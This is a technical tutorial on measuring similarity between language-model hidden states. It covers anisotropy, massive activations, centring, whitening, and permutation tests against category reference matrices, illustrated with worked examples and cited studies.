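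yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ (AᵀA) zⱼ

The matrix AᵀA contains the dot products between the features' directions. If "dog" activates only one feature and "hammer" activates only another, their feature lists have a cosine of 0. But if the two features' directions are 60 degrees apart, the hidden states have a cosine of 0.5. In a second model where the same two directions are at right angles, the hidden states would have a cosine of 0. The similarity matrix of hidden states therefore depends on both which features the items share and how the model arranges those features' directions.

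Two models can encode identical features and still have weakly correlated similarity matrices. If each model encodes the features in independent random directions, the expected correlation is about m/(m + n), where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. For 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, that is 0.09. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that some pairs of systems with only some features in common scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features were more compressed.

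There is less evidence that SAEs solve this problem in practice. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found that SAE features matched the true features better than neurons did, but in toy models whose true features are known. Liu and colleagues tested two trained vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, which makes this result less surprising. They also caution that SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features.

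SAE features can also hide a category. If an SAE has one feature for dogs and another for cats but none for animals, "dog" and "cat" get a cosine of 0, even if the two features point in similar directions because dogs and cats are alike. So it makes sense to compute both matrices and be cautious about a block that appears in only one.

### How many items to average

A category's vector is usually the average of its items' vectors, and the number of items affects every cosine in the matrix. Suppose each item's vector, once centred (by subtracting the mean over all items), is the sum of a category signal and noise. The signal has squared length s² and is the same for all items in the category. The noise has expected squared length σ² and is independent from item to item. Averaging n items leaves the signal unchanged but partly cancels the noise, reducing its expected squared length to σ²/n.

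Now take two averages from the same category, each over n different items. Independent noise has an expected dot product of 0 with the signal and with other noise, so the expected dot product of the two averages is just s². Each average has an expected squared length of s² + σ²/n. Dividing one by the other gives, to a good approximation, the expected cosine:

cos ≈ s² / (s² + σ²/n)

With s² = 1 and σ² = 9, the cosine is 0.1 for single items, 0.5 for averages of 9 and 0.9 for averages of 81. In the same model, two tool words may thus look almost unrelated, while the averages of two large sets of tool words are nearly identical.

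The same effect distorts comparisons between categories. To find the expected cosine between two category averages, compute the formula above for each category, multiply the two results, take the square root, and multiply by the cosine between the noise-free signals. Suppose that this noise-free cosine is 0.8 for every pair of categories, and that s² and σ² are as before:

| Items in the two categories | Noise-free cosine | Expected cosine |
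|---|---|---|
| 81 and 81 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 81 and 9 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Sorting these categories by size would produce a bright block of large categories in the matrix, even though all the categories are equally similar. The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of items from each category. This may not be enough, because a category with more varied items has a larger σ² and needs more items.

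Researchers should therefore report split-half reliability for each category. They can compute it by dividing the items at random into two halves, averaging each half, taking the cosine between the two averages, and repeating this for many random divisions. If the mean cosine is r, the reliability of the average over all the items is about 2r/(1 + r) (the Spearman–Brown formula). With 80 items and the values above, the halves have a cosine of about 0.82 and the reliability of the full average is 0.90. Dividing the cosine between two categories by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the noise-free cosine, but this estimate is very unstable if the reliabilities are low.

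High reliability does not show that the shared signal is meaning, because the effects of a shared template or length don't average out either. How the data are split also matters. Ten tool words in 50 sentences each give 500 hidden states but only ten words. Splitting the sentences at random puts the same words in both halves, so anything peculiar to those words looks like a property of tools.

### Four ways to extract vectors for 5,000 nouns

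Schiekiera and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the extraction method changes a similarity matrix. They used four methods to extract vectors for their 5,000 common English nouns from each of the eight models, all instruction-tuned and with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One method averaged each noun's vectors over 50 sentences from web text. The other three each used a single fixed prompt, either the question about the word's meaning or the instructions for one of two word-association tasks. In every case they averaged over the noun's tokens, centred the vectors and computed cosines at each layer.

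For the comparison with the models' own answers, the researchers built two reference matrices from the association tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, enough to pair it once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to a noun, 126 times per noun. For each task, the researchers counted how often each response followed each noun, gave less weight to responses that were common across all nouns, and took the cosine between the nouns' rows of weighted counts. "Dog" and "wolf" are similar in such a matrix if they draw similar responses. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

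Three more reference matrices served as baselines. One came from FastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector learned from web text, and one from BERT, an older language model. The third, a consensus matrix, was the average of the similarity matrices from all layers of the seven other models. The table gives the correlations with the hidden-state matrices, averaged over all layers and models.

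| Reference matrix | All four strategies | Average of 50 sentences | Three fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The consensus correlation is far higher than expected if the models arranged their features independently. In the example with ten times as many features as dimensions, even an average over infinitely many such models would correlate at only about 0.3 with a single model. Either the eight models arrange their features in related ways, or a few strong features dominate the similarities. Part of the agreement may come from the method, because the consensus matrix used the same prompts or sentences as the matrix it was compared with.

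Forced choice did much better than free association, probably because every noun draws on the same 5,000 possible responses. In free association the model can answer with any word, so two related nouns may share few responses and their cosine is noisy. A low correlation with free association is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the structure.

The choice of text around the noun affected all five correlations. For forced choice, the correlation was 0.35 with averaged sentences and 0.46 with either set of task instructions. The instructions for free association worked as well as those for forced choice, so a match between the prompt and the task can't explain the difference. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that natural sentences mix a word's senses and topics and dilute what is specific to the word. Noise that remains after averaging the sentences could also explain the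 gap. The paper doesn't report split-half reliability, which would help test this. If averages over two sets of 25 sentences were nearly identical for each noun, noise could not account for much of the gap.

Tikhomirova and Wulff got the opposite ranking, with averaged sentences slightly ahead of the question about meaning. This may be because their linear models could give no weight to directions that reflect topic, whereas cosine similarity includes every direction. Their models also predicted human ratings and corpus statistics rather than the LLMs' own answers.

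The layer that best matched forced choice also differed, at about 30% of the network's depth with the three fixed prompts and about 72% with averaged sentences. In a 32-layer model, those depths correspond to roughly layers 10 and 23. A claim that word meaning "emerges" at a certain layer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt used.

The researchers also repeated the comparison within 21 semantic classes, using only pairs of nouns from the same class. Forced choice beat free association in 20 classes and tied in the other, quantities. Its lead was largest for abstract classes, at 0.32 for cognition, 0.30 for attributes and 0.29 for feelings, and smaller for concrete ones, at 0.15 for plants and animals and 0.10 for food. The correlation with forced choice also rose with word frequency, from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most common. These results concern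 the finer structure inside each class and don't show whether animals form a block apart from food.

The match is also weaker for close neighbours than the correlations might suggest. On average, only 20% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were among its five nearest in the forced-choice matrix, compared with 51% for the consensus. When the researchers predicted similarities between new nouns, adding both kinds of behaviour to the three baselines raised the explained variance only from 0.569 to 0.587.

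Schiekiera and colleagues note that their results may not extend to other parts of speech, rarer words or other languages. They also note that the forced-choice matrix depends on how they assembled the candidate sets. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show that any feature of the hidden states caused the models' choices. To test that, they propose changing or removing specific activations and checking whether the answers shift as predicted.

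## Choosing the similarity measure

With one vector per item, the usual next step is to compute the cosine for every pair. On hidden states, this can give a value close to 1 for any two items, related or not. Four invented vectors show how:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cat | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Car | 10 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Bus | 10 | −1 | −0.5 |

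The first coordinate is the same for every word, the second separates animals from vehicles, and the third reflects an irrelevant property that dog shares with car. Dog has a cosine of 0.995 with cat, 0.980 with car and 0.975 with bus. The order is sensible, but on a colour scale from 0 to 1 all four words would look identical.

### The common direction

Hidden states tend to share a common direction, which researchers call anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three early language models by averaging the cosine over random pairs of words. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy changes what a given cosine means. If a word's hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, they seem nearly identical, but if random words average 0.99, the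 word's hidden states are less alike than those of random words.

Newer models have the same problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared 21 models and found average similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs at the layers where different languages overlapped most. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), pairs of unrelated questions averaged above 0.90 in several Qwen models. The average can also depend on which vectors one compares. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that carries a running state instead of using attention. Ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999 between their final states, but 0.453 between the model's outputs averaged over tokens.

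A simple correction is to subtract the random-pair average μ and rescale, so that unrelated items score about 0 and identical ones still score 1:

(cos − μ) / (1 − μ)

In the example, μ is 0.984 over the six pairs, and dog's rescaled similarity is 0.7 with cat, −0.2 with car and −0.5 with bus. Rescaling makes layers and models with different baselines easier to compare. However, it stretches all the cosines in a matrix equally, so it can't change which items are most similar or the matrix's Pearson correlation with a reference matrix.

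A high random-pair average also doesn't show how the vectors vary around their common direction. Holmström and colleagues therefore counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance. (The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation, and so on.)

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
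|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

Qwen3 and OPT have the same average cosine, but their vectors vary in very different ways. Thousands of directions contribute to the differences between vectors in OPT, while two directions account for nearly all the variance in Qwen3. Those two directions may not contain the information a researcher is looking for. At the layers where Holmström and colleagues found this concentration of variance, a classifier given only the top components identified the language of the text no better than chance, while one given the remaining components was right 96 to 99% of the time.

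This geometry doesn't seem to harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 showed it most strongly, yet they were also best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

### A few very large coordinates

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. In the example, the first coordinate contributes 0.988 to every cosine. The second adds or subtracts 0.010, and the third adds or subtracts 0.002.

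Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this calculation for four early transformers whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. One to five coordinates often dominated the average similarity between random tokens, and in two layers of XLNet a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. These coordinates could also determine which pairs looked most similar. Removing the largest contributor from XLNet's last layer produced cosines that explained only about 3% of the variance in the original ones.

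They then set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. Many of these coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. A matrix of raw cosines can therefore mostly reflect punctuation and position.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a more extreme version in larger models, with a few values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appeared in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same kind of outlier in newer Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, which then persist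 until late blocks cancel them. The affected tokens end up with almost the same vector regardless of the text.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sequences of five random tokens without the usual start marker, and the first token still developed massive activations. In a similarity matrix, a word given to the model alone, with no start marker, is itself the first token, so its vector may be nearly the same as any other word's. The first token can also dominate an average over a whole sentence. If its vector has a length of 1,000 and the nine others have a length of 10, it contributes more than ten times as much to the average as the rest together. It is therefore safer to leave out the first token and check the remaining vectors for unusual lengths.

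Activation sizes seem to differ a lot between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues list massive activations for Llama-3-8B. Both results could be right if the first study mostly measured tokens that don't have them.

It is also unclear whether future models will avoid these outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them without making the model worse at predicting text. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that the outliers reappeared in small models redesigned to make them unnecessary.

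### Centring and its side effects

Centring the example means subtracting the average vector, (10, 0, 0), which leaves dog at (0, 1, 0.5) and cat at (0, 1, −0.5). The centred cosines are:

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Car | −0.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bus | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The two categories are now easy to see. However, dog and bus are not opposites in meaning, even though their cosine is −1. Negative values are unavoidable because centred vectors always add up to zero. If K centred vectors all have length L, the squared length of their sum is

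0 = K L² + (sum of the dot products over all ordered pairs of different items)

There are K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so their average dot product is −L²/(K − 1), and their average cosine is

−1 / (K − 1)

With four items, the average is −1/3, as in the table. With 50, it is about −0.02, so the effect is small for large sets but substantial for a matrix of five or ten category averages. With two items, the cosine is −1 whatever the items are.

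Every entry also depends on which other items are in the set. Without bus, the average vector moves towards the animals, and the cosine between dog and cat falls from 0.60 to 0.32. With only dog and cat, it is −1. In a set of 90 animals and 10 tools, the average is close to the animals, so the tools look more tightly grouped than they would in a balanced set. Centred cosines from different studies are therefore hard to compare. One remedy is to compute the average once, from a large and varied set of items, and subtract it in every analysis.

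Some direct evidence suggests that centring helps. When Schiekiera and colleagues left out centring and again predicted the similarities between new nouns, the explained variance fell from 58.7% to 50.3%, and the contribution of the models' forced-choice answers fell from 2.2 percentage points to 0.4. But centring changed the similarities they were predicting, so the higher figure means that the centred similarities were more predictable, not necessarily closer to meaning.

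Centring may matter much less for questions about nearest neighbours. Holmström and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average.

Centring can also fail. Suppose the first coordinate is 12 for dog and bus but 8 for cat and car, perhaps because of their position in the prompt. The average is still (10, 0, 0), but dog now has a centred cosine of −0.62 with cat and 0.52 with bus. By raw cosine, cat is still the closest to dog, because changing a large coordinate that all the vectors share mostly changes their length. Once the average is subtracted, the same change affects their direction.

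### Other measures

**Pearson correlation** between two items subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, which does not remove the direction the vectors share. With thousands of coordinates averaging close to zero, the result is nearly the same as the raw cosine. In a units-by-units matrix, which correlates pairs of neurons across many inputs, Pearson correlation instead subtracts each neuron's average over the inputs, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations has no effect.

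**Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Centring doesn't change it, because all the points move together. Unlike the cosine, it depends on the vectors' lengths. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that when vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so both measures rank neighbours identically.

Whether to keep vector lengths depends on what they reflect. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used changes in hidden states to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine for the Qwen3 models, which suggests that most of the predictive information came from the size of the changes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an older Qwen model for mathematics, cosine sometimes worked as well or better.

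**Standardisation** subtracts the average, as centring does, and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the items, so a coordinate with huge variation counts no more than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by checking how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardisation worked best overall, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much.

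Raw cosines also made the last layers seem to lose much of the information about word meaning, but after standardisation these layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. A dominant coordinate can't explain why Tikhomirova and Wulff found the last layers less useful, because their linear models could give it little weight.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested two alternatives. The first replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector before correlating, so a value of 8,000 counts only as the largest. This helped at every layer, though often less than standardisation. The second centres the vectors and removes the top principal components. This generally worked, but the result depended heavily on the number of components removed.

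The next table applies these measures to the four words. The left columns use the original vectors, and the right columns use the version in which the first coordinate is 12 for dog and bus and 8 for cat and car. Higher values mean more similar, except for Euclidean distance, where lower values do.

| Measure | Dog–cat | Dog–car | Dog–bus | Dog–cat (changed) | Dog–car (changed) | Dog–bus (changed) |
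|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Centred cosine | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.62 | −0.90 | 0.52 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 4.12 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Cosine after standardisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cosine after removing the top component | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

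Pearson correlation puts dog about as close to bus as to cat, but only because the vectors have just three coordinates. The last two rows are more instructive because they show that a correction for dominant directions can remove a category that accounts for much of the variation between items. Removing the top component recovers the categories in the changed version, where that component is the irrelevant first coordinate. In the original version, the top component is the difference between animals and vehicles, so removing it deletes the categories and pairs dog with car. Standardisation gives the irrelevant third coordinate as much weight as the second, so dog is no closer to cat than to car.

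### When whitening erases the structure

Standardisation treats each coordinate separately, so it leaves any correlations between them in place. Whitening removes these correlations by centring the vectors, rewriting them in terms of their principal components, and dividing each component by its standard deviation. The vectors then vary equally in every remaining direction.

This can go badly wrong when there are more dimensions than items, as there usually are for hidden states. K centred vectors can vary in at most K − 1 directions. When they use all K − 1 of them, whitening with the items' own covariance makes every pair equally dissimilar. To see why, put the centred vectors in the rows of a matrix X and use its singular value decomposition:

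X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, S contains the amount of variation along each, and U contains the items' positions after whitening, up to a constant factor. The dot products between the whitened items are therefore proportional to the entries of U Uᵀ. The K − 1 columns of U are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Each also sums to zero, because the items are centred. Only one matrix is possible under these conditions:

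U Uᵀ = I − (1/K) J

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of 1s. Each diagonal entry is 1 − 1/K and each off-diagonal entry is −1/K, so every cosine between different items is −1/(K − 1). The original data have dropped out completely.

The changed version of the four-word example is such a case. Its coordinates are uncorrelated, so standardisation is equivalent to whitening. The four words vary in three directions, and every cosine between different words is −1/3, as the table shows. A matrix of 50 category averages in 4,096 dimensions would normally be just as uniform, with every off-diagonal entry about −0.02. Having slightly more items than dimensions hardly helps. With 5,000 nouns in 4,096 dimensions, the whitened cosines between different nouns would typically be smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

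To whiten the vectors, a researcher should therefore estimate the covariance from a separate sample with many times more hidden states than dimensions. The same transform can then be used on any set of items, and it won't automatically remove the structure among them.

Another option is linear discriminant analysis, which scales the vectors by the variation within groups. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Geometry of Concepts* to look for relations such as country to capital in Gemma-2-2b. If the step from Austria to Vienna were the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern, the four points would form a parallelogram. Before scaling, such sets of points usually didn't, partly because the strongest direction in the early hidden states reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. Keeping only the directions in which groups differ a lot relative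 to the variation within them made the parallelograms much clearer. But the method chooses those directions using the group labels, and with many dimensions and few items it can find directions that separate even random groups. It is therefore safer to fit it on some items and compute the matrix on others.

### Whether cosines are arbitrary

All these corrections assume that hidden states have a meaningful scale along each direction. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this assumption fails for the embeddings of some recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict the user's interest from the dot product.

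If a user has the vector (2, 1) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions, which are dot products, are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of both items by 3 and dividing the user's first coordinate by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions satisfy it equally well, and the cosine depends on incidental details of training.

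Steck and colleagues found a permissible scaling, an extreme case that resembles whitening, in which the cosine between any two different items is exactly 0. When they simulated 1,000 items in five known clusters, different scalings gave very different similarity matrices from the same data. A second common objective, which penalizes large user and item vectors separately, doesn't allow this rescaling, so its cosines are unique, though they aren't necessarily the best measure of meaning.

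Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but argues that the training objective is at fault, not the cosine. Requiring all item vectors to have length 1 during training prevents arbitrary scaling. Normalizing them after training is too late, because the scaling has already changed their directions.

Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't demonstrate this. Their exact argument may not carry over to LLM hidden states. In the design that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe, the model divides each hidden state by its length before every attention or MLP block. Multiplying the coordinates by different factors would change those lengths by different proportions for different tokens, so later weights could not fully compensate.

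A weaker form of the concern still applies, because the next block multiplies the hidden state by learned matrices that can amplify small coordinates and nearly cancel large ones, while cosine similarity weights all coordinates equally. Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, which set coordinates to zero, suggest that such rescaling happens. Park and colleagues' causal inner product is one attempt to derive a better scaling from the model itself.

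### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which items in this set are relatively similar? | Centred cosine | Values depend on the set, and a dominant coordinate can still decide them |
| Are items more alike than random ones, and does this differ between models? | Raw cosine, corrected with the random-pair average | Doesn't change the ranking of pairs |
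| Do the items differ in the size of their vectors as well as the direction? | Euclidean distance | Large coordinates and unusual tokens dominate |
| Is there structure that a few coordinates hide? | Cosine after standardisation, or rank correlation | Gives noise in small coordinates more weight |
| Do two neurons respond to the same inputs? | Pearson correlation across inputs | Both may respond to a confound |

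For semantic categories, centred cosine is a reasonable default, but it shouldn't be the only measure. Reporting the raw cosines as well shows how strong the common direction is, and repeating the analysis with standardised vectors shows whether a few coordinates produced the blocks. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the random-pair average and the number of components needed to cover most of the variance, which let a reader judge how much a similarity score reflects the geometry of the space. As with layers, one should choose the main measure before looking at the blocks, or choose it using separate items.

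If two measures disagree, calculating each coordinate's contribution to the cosines can help explain why. For example, words for animals might form a block with centred cosine but not after standardisation. If one coordinate accounts for most of the block and also varies with the word's position in the prompt, the block is probably an artefact. If that coordinate still separates animals from vehicles when position is held fixed, standardisation may have hidden a real distinction.

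## Testing whether the matrix matches the categories

Once a researcher has a similarity matrix, the next step is to test whether the categories account for its pattern. Take this matrix for six words (the numbers are invented, and stand for cosines after subtracting the average of a large separate sample):

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Hammer | Saw | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
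| **Cat** | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Horse** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Hammer** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Saw** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Drill** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The animals and the tools seem to form two blocks, although hammer is as similar to horse as it is to drill.

### Similarity within and between categories

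The simplest test compares the average similarity within categories with the average between them. With the diagonal left out, the six pairs from the same category average 0.50 and the nine mixed pairs average 0.10, a contrast of 0.40. Reporting each category separately (0.53 for animals and 0.47 for tools) also helps, since one very tight category can produce a large overall contrast even if another isn't grouped at all.

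We can test whether chance could produce such a contrast by keeping the matrix fixed and shuffling the labels. One shuffle might put dog, cat and drill in one category and horse, hammer and saw in the other. The p-value is the share of possible groupings, including the real one, whose contrast is at least as large as the real grouping's. The real grouping has by far the largest contrast, and the next largest is 0.07. But six items can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p can't be lower than 1/10.

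### Why to shuffle labels and not entries

An ordinary t-test on the same 15 entries gives a p-value below 0.0001. The test is invalid here because it treats the entries as independent observations, when they all come from six vectors. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 entries, and each item contributes to n − 1 of them. If the vector for "dog" is unusual, five entries change together. The entries also constrain each other geometrically. If the cosine is 0.9 for dog and cat and also for cat and horse, it must be at least 0.62 for dog and horse.

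Shuffling the entries themselves has the same flaw. There are 5,005 ways to choose which six of the 15 entries count as "same category", and only two of them do as well as the real choice, so p would be 0.0004. Most of these choices don't correspond to any grouping of the words. For example, one might count dog and cat as the same category, and cat and horse, but not dog and horse. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual cortex, avoids shuffling entries because it produces "an implausibly easy null". Shuffling the labels reorders the rows and columns of the reference matrix together, which keeps each item's similarities attached to that item.

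The difference matters even more for large matrices. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared hidden states for 324 prompts, which make 52,326 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 323 of them. A test that treated them as independent would find almost any tiny correlation significant. Yuan and Su instead tested significance by shuffling the prompt labels 1,000 times.

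The number of possible groupings sets a floor for the p-value:

| Items, in two equal groups | Possible groupings | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 1,716 | 0.0006 |

A permutation test on six tasks in two groups of three can't give a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, however clear the blocks in the matrix are. Each grouping is produced by 72 of the 720 possible orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) put the minimum at seven items because six allow only 720 orderings, and their software requires 20.

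With more items, there are too many groupings to list, so researchers shuffle the labels at random N times. If k of those shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), which is never zero. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) lists several p-values as 0.0 in its tables, which according to the text means at most 0.1%.

The shuffle also has to match the experimental design. If each word appears in ten sentences, the labels should be shuffled across words, so that all ten sentences for a word keep the same label. In a crossed design, where every concept appears in every format, shuffling the concept labels within each format leaves any effect of format in place.

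### Correlation with a reference matrix

Next comes the correlation between the upper triangle of the matrix and a reference matrix with a 1 for each pair from the same category. For the six words it is 0.87. It contains the same information as the contrast:

r = contrast × √(q(1 − q)) / s

where q is the share of pairs from the same category (here 0.4) and s is the standard deviation of all the entries (here 0.2245). Shuffling the labels changes neither q nor s, so both tests give the same p-value. The advantage of the correlation is that it also works for graded predictions, such as human similarity ratings, or a reference matrix that puts dog closer to horse than to trout and closer to trout than to hammer.

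The formula also explains why correlations with category matrices are often low: when there are many small categories, q is tiny and even perfect blocks can't produce a high correlation. Yuan and Su's prompts express 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens (inferring B from A and "if A then B"), in six forms: English, French, Chinese, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They computed Spearman correlations, which use the ranks of the entries, for five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. About 5% of prompt pairs share a concept and 16% share a form. If every pair with the same concept were more similar than every other pair, and no similarities were tied, the correlation would be 0.39. The corresponding limit for form is 0.64.

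| | Concept | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Peak correlation, lowest of five models | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Peak correlation, highest of five models | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Concept does better against these limits than its raw correlations suggest, but form still clearly dominates. All the correlations were significant at p < 0.001, but we can infer little about the size of an effect from its p-value. Yuan and Su used the hidden state of the last token, so part of the effect of form may come from the way Python code and French sentences tend to end.

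The choice of correlation matters when testing whether a category matrix or a more detailed one fits better. Nili and colleagues simulated data with a known correct reference matrix and found that, with Spearman correlation, two simple category matrices appeared to fit significantly better than the correct one. They recommend Kendall's τ_A, which counts the pairs of entries that the two matrices rank in the same order, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Ties add nothing to the score, so a category matrix gains nothing from giving all pairs of animals the same similarity.

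### The noise ceiling

Noise also limits how high the correlation can go. If another set of sentences would have given a noticeably different matrix, no reference matrix can match both perfectly. The noise ceiling is the expected correlation for the correct reference matrix, given this noise. It extends the idea behind split-half reliability from a single category to a whole matrix.

Nili and colleagues use several people's brain data to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the correlation the true model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data. They correlate each person's similarity matrix with the average of everyone's matrices, which gives an upper bound because the average includes that person's own noise. Correlating each matrix with the average of the other people's matrices gives a lower bound.

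A language model normally produces the same hidden states each time it reads the same text, so researchers have to vary the text to get the equivalent of different people. They could compute five matrices for the same nouns, each from a different set of ten sentences, and treat them as five people. If the bounds were 0.60 and 0.68, a category matrix with an average correlation of 0.58 across the five would account for nearly all the structure that is stable across sets of sentences. If the average were only 0.25, the categories would leave out much of that stable structure, perhaps because some pairs of animals are consistently more similar than others. The template should also vary between sets, because the effects of a shared template would count as stable structure.

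When the reference matrix comes from people, disagreement among them also limits how closely a model's matrix can match it. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of sentences by people and by LLMs. It randomly divided the human participants into two groups and used the correlation between the groups' matrices as a baseline for the correlation between people and a model.

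### What the category explains beyond its rivals

A significant correlation may still come from a confound, such as shared words. If the experimenter can't remove it from the inputs, a regression can estimate how much the category explains beyond it:

similarity of i and j = b₀ + b₁ × same category + b₂ × word overlap + b₃ × difference in length + error

Each predictor is a matrix over the same items. Suppose that the category alone explains 40% of the variance in the similarities, word overlap alone explains 35%, and both together explain 45%. The category then adds 10 points beyond word overlap, and word overlap adds 5 beyond the category. Either could account for the other 30 points, and no regression can divide them between the two. If a competing predictor follows the category very closely, almost all the explained variance is shared, and the only solution is to choose inputs that separate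 the two better.

A regression also controls only for competing factors that someone has measured. Papadimitriou and Prince compared word embeddings with random groups matching their verb classes in number and size, which shows how an arbitrary grouping would score. But they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of word frequency from that of some other properties they tested.

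In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether models represent 9 and 10 as further apart than their sizes imply, because one has a single digit and the other has two. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 also tend to differ more in size, which could explain a larger distance between them. To account for this, he predicted the distance between each pair of numbers from 4 to 20 using the difference in their logarithms, then added a predictor for pairs that straddle 10. In the middle layers of six models, the added predictor explained an extra 5 to 27% of the variance on average. His significance test for this step treats the 136 pairs as independent, so its p-values are too low, but the percentages don't depend on that assumption.

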